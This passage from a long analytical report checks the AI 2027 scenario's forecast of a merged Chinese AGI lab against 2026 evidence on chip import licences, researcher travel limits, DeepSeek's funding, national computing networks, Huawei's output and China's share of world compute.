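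At least one omission may have an even simpler explanation. A video channel posted only the first 46 minutes of a three-hour podcast with Kokotajlo and Alexander, which left out a later section on the race with China. The study cites this as a sign of editorial preference, but the uploader may just have stopped there. In any case, all nine items predate the fictional merger by more than a year.

The study suggests watching for systematic blocking of foreign AGI forecasts, more uniform discussion at home, or an official line on China's AGI ambitions. Any of these changes would be more informative than the original coverage but still ambiguous, since Beijing could also tighten censorship because people were worried about their jobs.

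### What would separate the two views

ChinaTalk suggests looking for radical centralisation of resources together with a change in what officials say. Where the chips go is the better guide. If new chips ordered by Alibaba, Tencent and others started going to one developer, that would be hard to explain without something like a merger. A larger national computing network would be weak evidence of a single project, since it can serve thousands of customers. The new state company described in The News International's *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy* is also weak evidence, since it pools data and shares it across industries.

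To be evidence of a single project, a public order would have to name a lead organisation, give it a budget and a deadline, and require companies to hand over model weights, not just mention AGI. If Beijing kept the order secret, outsiders might still see leading researchers from several companies stop publishing within a few months of one another, or turn up at the same institute. Separate fundraising and competing model releases would be evidence against a single project, at least while they lasted.

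Closed models are a less reliable sign of a merger. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), the heads of Chinese AI companies told visitors in summer 2026 that the government wasn't pressing them to stop publishing their weights. Beijing was, however, reportedly considering limits on exports of advanced models. Such limits could come before a merger, but they could equally protect several companies that keep competing. A company might also close its models just to make more money.

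The best test would be how Beijing responds to a shock, such as an American company showing that its AI can run a research programme without people. If Beijing then gave more chips to several competing companies, the prediction of a merger would have failed under the conditions its supporters specify. If it instead put one organisation in charge and moved the others' chips there, years of documents about AI in factories would have been a poor guide to its choice.

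## What the Chinese state has done with its AI companies and chips

In 2026 Beijing tightened its control over AI researchers, imported chips and foreign takeovers, but it did not visibly begin the merger that *AI 2027* places in the middle of that year. The table compares the scenario's timetable with events up to December 2026.

| Step in AI 2027 | When | Record to December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
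| AI companies must share information | Mid-2026 | No known order, though some companies publish model weights for anyone to use | No public sign |
| The best researchers merge around DeepCent | Mid-2026 to mid-2027 | DeepSeek raises money from investors and prepares a stock listing, and its rivals order their own chips | Opposite |
| The state decides who gets chips | Mid-2026 | Officials license imports of Nvidia's H200 company by company | Partly happened |
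| One site gets over 80% of new chips | Mid-2026 | Several companies get about 10,000 H200s each | Opposite |
| One guarded site houses the main data centre | Founded mid-2026, 2 GW by February 2027 | Plans for a network of many data centres | No public sign |
| Researchers move to the site | "Eventually" | Some researchers need permission to leave the country but stay with their companies | No public sign |

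"No public sign" is the weakest of these verdicts because it rests mostly on reporting about chips, money and travel, by journalists who weren't looking for a secret lab. The "opposite" verdicts are firmer, since a government planning to merge the country's AI companies within months would have little reason to let the best known of them prepare a stock listing.

### How the forecasters graded themselves

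In their first self-assessment, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded only the predictions for 2025, which was too early to test the merger. They found that the leading American companies were within about two months of one another, whereas the scenario had OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind. The scenario also expected one company to pull away in the United States, and that hadn't happened by early 2026 either.

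The August 2026 grading was the first to cover the merger, and its verdict was "more of a miss". In February 2026, Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, a small play-money prediction market, had given only a 9% chance that the Communist Party would nationalise AI research by the end of the year.

The prediction could still be right but late. The scenario has the merger starting in mid-2026, about 15 months after its publication. In August, the AI Futures Project put actual progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, which would stretch those 15 months to between 17 and 21. The merger would then start between about September 2026 and January 2027, so by December a slower pace could explain the delay for only about another month. However, a leader's decision needn't keep pace with AI progress, and it could still come suddenly in 2027.

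### Permission to leave the country

China has restricted travel by AI staff in stages. In February 2025, officials advised leading AI executives and researchers against visiting the United States and its allies but did not forbid it. They worried that travellers would reveal China's progress and that a foreign government might detain them as bargaining chips. From early 2026, Beijing limited travel abroad by some top AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. In March, the authorities stopped two co-founders of Manus, an AI startup with Chinese origins, from leaving while officials reviewed its $2 billion sale to Meta. Beijing later ordered Meta to undo the purchase. Lianhe Zaobao's *中美AI競賽｜人才「保衛戰」燒向家人？* (2026) reports this sequence, drawing on the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg for the travel limits.

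The restrictions then became more formal. Rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on people whom officials consider a danger to industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI executives needed approval even for short trips. Etnet's *彭博：中國升級頂尖AI人才海外出行限制，配偶子女也受限* (2026), a Hong Kong summary of that report, adds that officials plan to lengthen the list of restricted people, though it is unclear whether every listed person's family needs approval.

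China has long restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, leading university researchers and the heads of state companies. It now also restricts some AI researchers at private companies, which is the closest Beijing has publicly come to the relocation in *AI 2027*. These controls keep knowledge inside China, but they don't move it between companies. An Alibaba researcher who can't fly to San Francisco still works for Alibaba and competes with DeepSeek.

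Beijing also has an ordinary reason to restrict travel, which is to keep AI researchers from leaving. Lianhe Zaobao cites figures from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, showing that China lost 1,729 more top AI researchers than it gained in 2025. However, the share of AI researchers with Chinese first degrees who work in China rose from 57% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. Beijing might restrict travel whether or not it planned a merger, but if it later decided on one, it would already have a list of the people it needed.

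### Two governments license the same chip

A Chinese company that wants to buy Nvidia's H200 chip needs permission from both Washington and Beijing. Washington has approved about ten customers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Beijing was slower, but in July 2026 Chinese officials reportedly told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers, possibly under 200,000 in total, for training models. The companies were to prefer Chinese chips for inference (running a finished model). CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report, attributes this account to The Information, a technology publication.

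The first H200 deliveries came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong without Beijing's approval for import.

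An H200 does about as much computation as an H100, with more memory, so the stockpile amounts to roughly 600,000 H100e. In *AI 2027*, smugglers bring 450,000 H100e into China in the year to mid-2026, and the leadership uses smuggled chips to support its AI push. The real leadership has held back a legal supply a third larger. This is the strongest evidence that Beijing had not committed itself to a race for AGI by November 2026, because the delay immediately deprives the companies of computing power and mainly helps Chinese chipmakers later. The companies clearly want the chips, since by the end of October mainland sellers were asking over six million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price of a year earlier.

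The size of the stockpile is uncertain because the estimate of 600,000 chips comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. At $20,000–30,000 each, that would be 80,000–120,000 chips. Unless the estimate is too high, Nvidia must have recorded most of the 600,000 as sales in another quarter or not yet recorded them as sales.

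Even so, the import licences are a form of central allocation. Officials decide how many of these chips each company gets, and their guidance reserves them for training, as a planner who cared about frontier models would. But they divide the chips among competitors, which also place large orders of their own. Reuters found that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered over three million Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards with a combined list price above $35 billion. These cards are weaker and comply with American export rules.

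Beijing is stricter about chips in data centres it funds. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told state-funded projects less than 30% complete to remove any foreign AI chips. Al Bayan's *الصين تستثمر 295 مليار دولار لتطوير مراكز بيانات الذكاء الاصطناعي* also describes a move towards requiring domestic chips in state-backed data centres. A lab like DeepCent in such a data centre would have to train on Huawei's chips or get an exemption.

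China's supply of American chips may shrink further. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said, without giving a reason, that the company had stopped shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, the US government had moved a day earlier to limit chip sales to foreign data centres that plan to give Chinese companies remote access. If China loses both direct purchases and remote access, the argument for pooling its existing chips becomes stronger than it was when Beijing was refusing new ones.

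### State investors in DeepSeek

DeepSeek took outside money for the first time in June 2026, raising about $7.4 billion at a valuation above $50 billion. According to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*, a Wall Street Journal report, the government-backed National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund contributed about $150 million. The fund had earlier considered leading the round, but the largest contributor was DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who put in about $3 billion. He had owned nearly 90% of the company before the round.

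Most investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, which gives them no vote and locks up their money for five years. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that only the state fund invested directly and kept its voting rights. At that valuation, though, $150 million buys about 0.3% of the company. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang had repeatedly told investors he remained committed to AGI. So DeepSeek has the goal that *AI 2027* gives DeepCent, but its founder still controls the company.

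The state's stake has probably grown since. DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion in a second round in October, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* lists some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions among the investors. In July Reuters had reported a planned valuation of about 500 billion yuan ($74 billion). If DeepSeek sold the new shares at that price, the whole round would amount to about a fifth of the company, so state investors could have gained influence from it but not ownership of the company. The party has other ways to instruct a private company, so a small stake doesn't show that Liang is free to refuse an order.

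DeepSeek is also preparing to list on the STAR Market, Shanghai's stock exchange board for technology companies, and aimed to apply in 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*. Zhipu, another developer, took money from city investment funds in 2025 and listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. A listed company can still come under state control, as many in China have, but it has to publish accounts, which would make it poorly suited to a secret project.

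The main developers still compete with one another. In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4, an open-weight model that runs on Huawei chips, and it later made a 75% discount on the Pro version permanent. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent train their own models and order their own chips. Asia Society finds that text models earn little inside China, so a growing share of Chinese laboratories' revenue comes from abroad. An airgapped project couldn't serve foreign customers. Open weights also achieve part of what compulsory sharing would, since Alibaba can study DeepSeek's model without an order from Beijing. But American companies can study it too, and a published model doesn't include the training data or records of failed experiments.

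### A market for spare computing power

The National Unified Computing Power Network is the real programme that sounds most like a merger of China's compute. It links data centres so that customers can rent capacity. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) describes a layout with eight national hubs, ten clusters of data centres and three zones that coordinate computing with electricity supply. More than 70 fast data corridors connect the hubs to other regions. In April 2026, China's leadership placed the network alongside water, electricity, telecommunications, underground pipelines and logistics in a programme called the "Six Networks".

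A national service platform matches companies that need computing power with data centres that have spare capacity, by connecting platforms in 31 provincial-level regions. For example, a software company in Shanghai that needs 200 chips for a week can send its data to a data centre in Inner Mongolia and pay the owner for the time. The owner keeps the chips and can rent them to someone else the following week. So far the arrangement works more like a booking service than a planning office that ranks AI projects by importance. By September 2026 the platform's marketplace had more than 10,000 business users and over 200 providers, and offered more than 300 large models. Some operators also run their own scheduling systems, such as China Telecom's Xirang.

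Idle chips spread across many data centres suit small jobs much better than frontier training. A large training run needs tens of thousands of chips that work together for months and exchange results every few seconds. A hundred data centres with 1,000 idle chips each would have 100,000 in total, but the chips would be of different makes, far apart and free at different times. OpenBrain also trains across several sites, but it controls whole campuses. To give DeepCent something comparable, the Chinese state would have to move other users off whole clusters and reserve them for DeepCent.

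Xinhua reports that China had 2,185 exaflops of "intelligent computing capacity" in June 2026, up 177% in a year. If the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, that is about 2.2 million H100e. This national total includes chips that companies use for their own work, so it doesn't measure how much capacity the platform can redirect.

The network could still make a later merger easier. The platform has collected billions of monitoring records, and officials may be able to tell from them where chips are and how busy they are. A government would need that information to requisition computing power, and it would have been harder to get in 2024.

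### The plan to spend 2 trillion yuan

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that Chinese agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years. The Insider's *Китай потратит $295 млрд на сеть дата-центров*, a Russian summary of that report, gives the main terms. The state telecoms companies China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the centres, which would form a single network by 2028. At least 80% of the technology, including the AI chips, would come from Chinese suppliers, above all Huawei. Most of the money would come from government borrowing, including bonds with terms of more than ten years, and the rest from state funds, bank loans and private capital. Bloomberg's sources warned that the plan was at an early stage and could change.

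In the reported plan, 80% is the share of equipment that Chinese companies make, and that equipment goes to many places, whereas in *AI 2027* 80% of new chips go to one place. The intended uses include health care, transport and city management. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research company Forrester, expects the network to connect scattered regional computing resources and give businesses wider access to powerful computers, according to Lenta.ru's *Партнер России потратит почти 300 миллиардов долларов на развитие ИИ* (2026).

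Spread over five years, the plan comes to about $59 billion a year. That is a twelfth of the $725 billion that American companies intended to spend on AI in 2026, though building is cheaper in China. The reported budget would be enough for a CDZ. At Dean's 2026 cost of $20,000 per H100e, the 5 million H100e that the zone holds in August 2027 would cost $100 billion, about a third of the budget.

The plan also leaves out what private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent spend on their own data centres. The official forecast is larger. Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) quotes a spokesperson for the state planning agency, who expects 4 trillion yuan of new investment in computing networks in 2026–2030, mainly from enterprises. Those enterprises include state ones like China Mobile, so most of the money may not be private. The two figures may overlap. Either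 way, Beijing plans to build a great deal of capacity through several owners.

### What a secret programme could hide

The early stages of the merger the AI Futures Project describes would be the easiest to conceal. Exchanging ideas takes meetings and a secure server, and sharing model weights takes a few disks. A committee could set research priorities for several companies without changing who owns them. None of this would show up in satellite images or published accounts.

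People would still know about an unannounced order, and in 2026 such information often leaked. Beijing doesn't appear to have announced its limits on private-sector AI staff leaving the country, yet Bloomberg had reported them by May, within about five months of their introduction. The guidance on H200 purchases also reached the press. A mid-2026 order binding several large companies would have had about half a year to leak. The lack of a reported leak is therefore decent evidence against an order that early, but poor evidence against one from November. The comparison with known leaks is also biased, because nobody can count the orders that never leaked, and officials would guard a national AGI project more closely than a travel rule.

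A single large site would be much harder to hide. Satellite images would show the construction months before the chips arrived, and infrared images could show the chips' heat once they were running. But neither can show which company is using a data centre or what it is training.

A project dispersed across ten sites of 200 MW each would exploit that weakness. Together the sites would match the CDZ's power in February 2027, but each would look like an ordinary large data centre. If the state builds its network as planned, it will have many such sites, and state companies will run both the buildings and the fibre between them. The project would be somewhat less efficient and would lose the protection of a single fenced site, but outsiders could watch the construction without recognising what it was for.

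Chip orders would be harder to disguise. Nvidia has to report its sales, and journalists found out about both the Hong Kong stockpile and the RTX orders. Huawei can deliver chips more quietly, but its customers would notice if 80% of the new supply went elsewhere, and their model releases would slow. Even small investors can reveal information. In July 2026 a Chinese luggage maker disclosed in a stock-exchange filing that it indirectly held about 0.01% of DeepSeek, which gave outsiders rare public evidence of DeepSeek's value.

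## How much compute a merged lab would have, and how close China is without one

*AI 2027* gives DeepCent most of China's chips and a stolen copy of Agent-2, and still leaves it behind OpenBrain. Many readers thought this underrated China. The AI Futures Project answered them in "Why America Wins", a blog post whose argument rests almost entirely on compute. Since then, researchers have counted China's chips more carefully, and Chinese companies have kept releasing strong models without merging. This evidence makes it possible to check how much compute a merged lab would have and whether China needs one to stay close.

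### Five times the chips, a few months ahead

The post puts the United States' share of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 at about 75%, China's at 15% and everyone else's at 10%, and projects that these shares will hold through 2027. Despite this fivefold advantage, the American lead in the scenario is only three to six months. The AI Futures Project thinks the lead depends on how much compute one project has, and each country's chips are divided among many companies and uses. Google had about 15% of the world's total, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. A merged Chinese project would have 10%, and the leading American project would have 15–20%, or 1.5 to 2 times as much.

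The group based its forecast of stable shares on prices and budgets. Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and the group tentatively estimated that export controls made compute 60% more expensive for them. Together these figures imply that China was adding about 16% as much compute as the United States, while its existing stock was 20% as large. The group's own numbers therefore imply that China's share would slowly shrink unless smuggling or state money made up the difference.

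The group assumes that the United States continues to enforce its chip controls poorly, that China centralises almost all of its compute while the United States barely centralises at all, and that China's merger starts in 2026 and is nearly complete by 2027. It considers these assumptions conservative because they favour China. Relaxing any of them would widen the American lead.

The assumption about centralising is milder than it sounds, because it puts only two-thirds of China's compute in the merged project (10 of 15 percentage points of the world total). The share for August 2027 is 75% in the scenario, and Dean's supplement has 90%. At 90%, the merged project would have 13.5% of the world's compute, not far below the bottom of the American range.

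The list also leaves out the chance that Washington would loosen the controls itself. On 8 December 2025 it announced that it would approve sales of Nvidia's H200, the most powerful AI chip it had ever approved for China (McGuire, *China's AI Chip Deficit*). Beijing then held up most of the imports, so China stayed short of chips partly by its own choice.

### Replies on chip-making, energy and talent

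The group thinks China can't make enough of its own chips by 2027. Huawei could design a chip almost as good as an H100, but it needed wafers from TSMC in Taiwan. SMIC, the Chinese alternative, produced a higher share of defective chips and had no access to extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML makes. If American enforcement of export controls stayed mediocre, China might make significant amounts of its own chips in the early 2030s. Strict enforcement that also covered equipment and components could delay independence to the late 2030s.

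China's advantage in electricity matters little in this argument because a country only needs power for the chips it has. The group expects the United States to find enough power for 2027 and 2028. The group's replies on energy and chip-making depend on AGI arriving soon, and it concedes that China would be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion came in the 2030s.

The group's longest reply is to the argument that China has more talent, with four times America's population and twice as many new science and engineering PhDs. The group says good ideas leak quickly between companies through papers, job moves and the models themselves, so neither country can get far ahead on ideas alone. It also thinks the United States is probably slightly ahead on algorithms. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In the group's model of the takeoff, a thousandfold increase in research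 talent makes progress only 25 times faster, so a Chinese advantage of two to four times "barely even registers".

That goes too far. If the same rule holds for small increases, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.4 times as fast, and quadrupling it about 1.9 times. Those gains are small compared with 25, but the American compute advantage that talent would have to offset is only 1.5 or 2 to 1. The point about leaks is stronger, but it is hard to reconcile with the scenario, because the group says many researchers would quit if a government isolated them on a secure military base without phones, and the Centralized Development Zone comes close to that.

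### Counting China's chips

China's real share of world compute is below 15%, though how far below depends on what is counted. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. Google alone owned about 25%. The Chinese figure covers chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, but not smuggled chips or computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

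Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a later count, based on customs records and domestic production instead of ownership, in which 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. That puts the American advantage at about seven to one instead of five to one. This count is more comparable to "Why America Wins", which also divides chips by country.

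Smuggling is the most uncertain part. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) makes two estimates of the chips smuggled by the end of 2025. The first starts with allegations in court cases and press investigations, which total nearly 300,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips, and scales this up to account for undetected smuggling. Its median is 530,000 H100e. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the amount they typically sell, and its median is 700,000 H100e. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what fraction of smuggling is detected.

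Trade data give some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Legal imports have added less compute than their cost suggests. China bought almost $18 billion of Nvidia's H20, a chip weakened to comply with US export controls, before Washington restricted it in April 2025. Epoch AI estimates that those chips provide only about 220,000 H100e, a third of its estimate for smuggled chips. After Washington lifted the restriction in July, Beijing discouraged further imports.

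Rented compute is the largest gap in all these counts. Chinese companies can use chips in foreign data centres that they couldn't legally import, including Nvidia's Blackwell generation. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, providers don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington would need rules requiring cloud providers to identify their customers. Rented chips would add little to a merged lab, because Beijing can't requisition them.

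### The merged lab at today's figures

These estimates are good enough to recalculate the compute of the lab that *AI 2027* expected in mid-2026. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes a New York Times figure of 1.16 million H100e for Chinese companies at the end of 2025. That is 5.8% of the 20 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates chipmakers had sold worldwide. This share agrees with the ownership count, so smuggled chips should be additional to the 1.16 million. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e.

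| Step | H100e | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Owned by Chinese companies, end of 2025 | 1.16M | Chip Briefing |
| Smuggled by end of 2025 | 0.66M | median estimate |
| Made by Huawei, January–June 2026 | 0.44M | half of the year's expected output |
| Smuggled, January–June 2026 | 0.24M | half of the 2025 estimate of 0.48M |
| Legally imported, January–June 2026 | about 0 | first H200s arrived in August |
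| **China, mid-2026** | **2.5M** | sum |
| Merged lab with half of China's chips | 1.25M | share in *AI 2027* for mid-2026 |
| Merged lab with two-thirds | 1.67M | share in "Why America Wins" |

The scenario's 3 million H100e for mid-2026 was therefore about a fifth too high, but well within the uncertainty. The low and high estimates for smuggling through 2025 would give China between 2.1 and 3.4 million. The total omits Chinese chipmakers other than Huawei and Nvidia cards too weak to need a licence. But its figure for Huawei is probably too high, since the company planned to start making one of its main chips only late in the year.

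The scenario was roughly right about two of its three sources of new chips. In the scenario, smugglers bring in 450,000 H100e in the year to mid-2026, and actual smuggling in calendar year 2025 is estimated at 480,000. Huawei adds 800,000 in the scenario, and its actual production for those twelve months was probably between 700,000 and 760,000. Most of the scenario's 250,000 H100e of legal imports did not arrive.

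The scenario's forecast of China's share of world compute was further off. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the world's stock grew at the same rate, the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would have grown to about 32 million by mid-2026. China would then have 8% of world compute, not the 12% in the scenario, whose figures imply a world total of only 25 million. Chinese supply came fairly close to the forecast, but the rest of the world bought far more than the AI Futures Project expected.

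A merged lab with two-thirds of China's chips would have had about 5% of world compute in mid-2026, half the 10% in "Why America Wins". The American leader was also smaller than the group expected. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million H100e in December 2025, about 9% of the chips sold by then or 11% of those in operation. Google DeepMind used 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. With two-thirds of China's chips on that date, the merged lab would have had 1.2 million H100e, about as much as Anthropic. OpenAI would have had about 1.4 times as much as the merged lab.

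The gap has probably widened in 2026. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute this year, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If its capacity also triples, it will have 5.2 million H100e in December. By the same method as in the table, China will have about 3.2 million and the merged lab 2.1 million, which makes OpenAI's advantage 2.5 to 1. Even if Beijing released the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong and the lab got two-thirds of them, the ratio would still be about 2 to 1.

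### One real site in Inner Mongolia

These totals describe chips scattered across the country. The best evidence of how fast China can gather them in one place is a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images and company disclosures that it has 81,000 H100e. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, the first building was running by June 2025, and the site reached its present size in August 2026. The CDZ, by contrast, has 2 million H100e within about eight months of its founding.

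Horinger has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the American data centre that ranks first in the world, which implies that Colossus 2 has nearly 1.2 million H100e. That is almost as much compute as the scenario's merged lab would have had in mid-2026 using half of China's chips.

Huawei's chips also need far more electricity than the scenario allows. Horinger's computers draw 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kW per H100e before cooling, while *AI 2027* gives the CDZ 1 kW per H100e in February 2027 with cooling included. A CDZ filled only with chips like Horinger's would need more than 4 GW for its first 2 million H100e. The 5 million it has in August would need over 10 GW, which is more than the completed Tianwan plant can supply. Smuggled Nvidia chips would reduce this, but there aren't nearly enough of them to fill the site. Horinger also costs an estimated $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100e, about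 twice what OpenBrain pays.

### The CloudMatrix objection

Some readers objected that Dean's compute forecast barely covered chip production in China. Their main example was the CloudMatrix 384, which Huawei announced a week after *AI 2027* appeared. It connects 384 of Huawei's 910C chips with very fast links, which makes up for the weakness of each chip. Nvidia's comparable system had 72 chips. Large systems like this are especially good for running big reasoning models quickly, and the takeoff in *AI 2027* relies on such models.

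On paper, the CloudMatrix had more compute than Nvidia's 72-chip system. Epoch AI's totals imply that a 910C is worth about 0.8 H100e, twice the scenario's rate, so the whole CloudMatrix comes to about 300 H100e. Nvidia's 72 chips come to 180 H100e at Dean's rate for the B200.

The AI Futures Project replied in a footnote that Huawei needed about twice the processor wafer area and twice the memory area to match Nvidia's performance, and was using wafers from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. The group thought this might double the manufacturing cost, and that the extra cost could grow once Huawei had to rely on Chinese parts. Dean's forecast had already counted domestic, smuggled and legally imported chips in China's total, so a better way of connecting chips didn't change that total.

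Huawei has since planned much larger systems, one with 8,192 chips to ship in late 2026 and one with 15,488 a year later. Epoch AI considers large systems arguably the area where Huawei competes best with Nvidia. But the thousands of chips in these systems can't all communicate at full speed, as the 384 could, so data sent to a distant chip may be delayed by congestion. The new systems' performance will depend on software that keeps the heaviest communication among neighbouring chips, and Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge how well they will perform.

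Software has caused the worst problems so far. Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Huawei chips, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years, though it accepted that they could train on Chinese ones at extra cost. But Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips now run popular models and are beginning to train some.

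DeepSeek's latest plans show the same division of labour. TechNode (2026) reports that the company intends to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to serve users, with no current plan to train on them. This makes economic sense because running a model often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it calculates. At an assumed price of $20,000, the 950DT matches Nvidia's B300 in memory speed per dollar, though it does less than a third as much calculation per dollar. A merged lab could use Huawei chips to run models and save its Nvidia chips for training, but so could any single company that owned both.

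The harder problem for Huawei is quantity. Its 880,000 H100e in 2026 are just under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The cause is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory rather than a lack of customers. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion on orders it already had. But only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Half of the 1.5 million use a slower type, and most of the rest depend on foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before the United States restricted it. That stockpile will probably run out this year.

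Using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make about 1 million H100e in 2028, hardly more than it makes now and only about 1% of Nvidia's expected output for that year. Even if Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much memory as it gets from Chinese factories, it would reach just 11% of Nvidia's output. On very optimistic assumptions about memory factories, Huawei might produce 12–18 million H100e in 2030.

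The critics were right that better system design would make weak chips more useful, and that the scenario rated the 910C too low. Neither correction raises the estimate of China's compute enough to change the balance before 2028. Their case gets stronger after 2030, as the AI Futures Project had already conceded.

### Months behind, without a merger

In "Why America Wins", China stays three to six months behind with a merged lab that has 10% of the world's compute. In reality, China is about as close without a merger and with fewer chips.

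In May 2026, Epoch AI put open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, about four months behind the strongest models on general capability. This only approximates the gap between countries, because it excludes Chinese models whose weights are private. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a gap of four to seven months. It tested only cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, so its figure is a better guide to one skill with military value than to general ability. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated a gap of about seven months.

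All of these concern models that outsiders can test. A company's best internal model can be months ahead of its best public one, so the real gap between labs may be larger. Companies also tune their models for well-known tests, which can make a lab that is behind look closer to the leader than it would be in everyday use.

China is probably this close partly because of distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had obtained more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. At 2,000 tokens (word fragments) each, those exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to pretrain its V3 model. So distillation can't replace this compute-heavy first stage of training or the chips it needs.

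Copied answers can help much more in the later stages of training, where a model learns to reason and use tools from a smaller number of good examples. DeepSeek showed this in January 2025, when it used about 800,000 examples to pass much of its own R1 model's reasoning ability to smaller models. Copying could plausibly save a follower months of trial and error. Nobody outside the companies knows how many, because finding out would require comparing a Chinese model with a version trained without the copied answers.

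But distillation can't be the whole explanation. Chinese laboratories publish original methods that American companies have adopted, and companies in both countries learn from each other without breaking any rules. "Why America Wins" itself says the leading companies in both countries stay within about a year of one another because secrets leak. On that view, several Chinese companies can follow closely without matching the leaders' spending on failed experiments, as long as they can learn from the leaders and have enough chips to repeat what worked.

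### When experiments become the scarce resource

So China doesn't need to merge its laboratories to stay close now, but it might if AI took over most of the research. Ideas would then be plentiful, and a laboratory's chips would limit how many it could test. This is the reasoning behind the 25-fold speedup from a thousandfold increase in talent. Four companies with a quarter of the chips each would often run the same experiment four times. They could avoid some of the duplication by sharing results, as in the first stage of the merger in *AI 2027*, but that wouldn't give any of them enough chips for the largest tests.

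Following the leading companies would get harder at the same time. A company whose best model is doing its research has a strong reason to keep that model private, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2. Competitors can't distil a model they can't query, and methods an AI invents inside a company may never be published. China would then have to run its own experiments or steal the weights.

Pooling could give a merged lab considerably more compute for research, because chips outside the lab could serve most customers. OpenAI used only about half of its compute for research and training in 2025, or about 870,000 H100e by December. A merged Chinese lab with two-thirds of the country's chips would have had 1.2 million, which would have put it ahead of OpenAI on paper if it had used them all for research. By December 2026, the merged lab would have 2.1 million to OpenAI's 2.6 million, assuming that OpenAI's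 capacity triples and half still goes to research. Poor software and mixed hardware would further reduce the Chinese lab's effective compute. If Huawei's output stays flat while American companies keep buying chips at the present rate, a merger in 2028 would help China much less than one in 2026.

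## Which assumptions the race depends on

DeepCent, the merged Chinese laboratory in *AI 2027*, never leads the race, but it matters because it follows so closely. Whenever American officials or OpenBrain's managers could slow down, someone points out that China is only a few months behind. That small gap depends on several assumptions, some far more important than others: China merges its laboratories, steals a model, starts early, protects its chips, gathers them at Tianwan and wants to race.

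### What the theft changes

In mid-2026 China's intelligence services expect to get only one chance to steal OpenBrain's weights, because the company will notice and improve its security. They can steal Agent-1 immediately, or wait for a better model and risk security becoming too good to breach. They wait and steal Agent-2 in February 2027.

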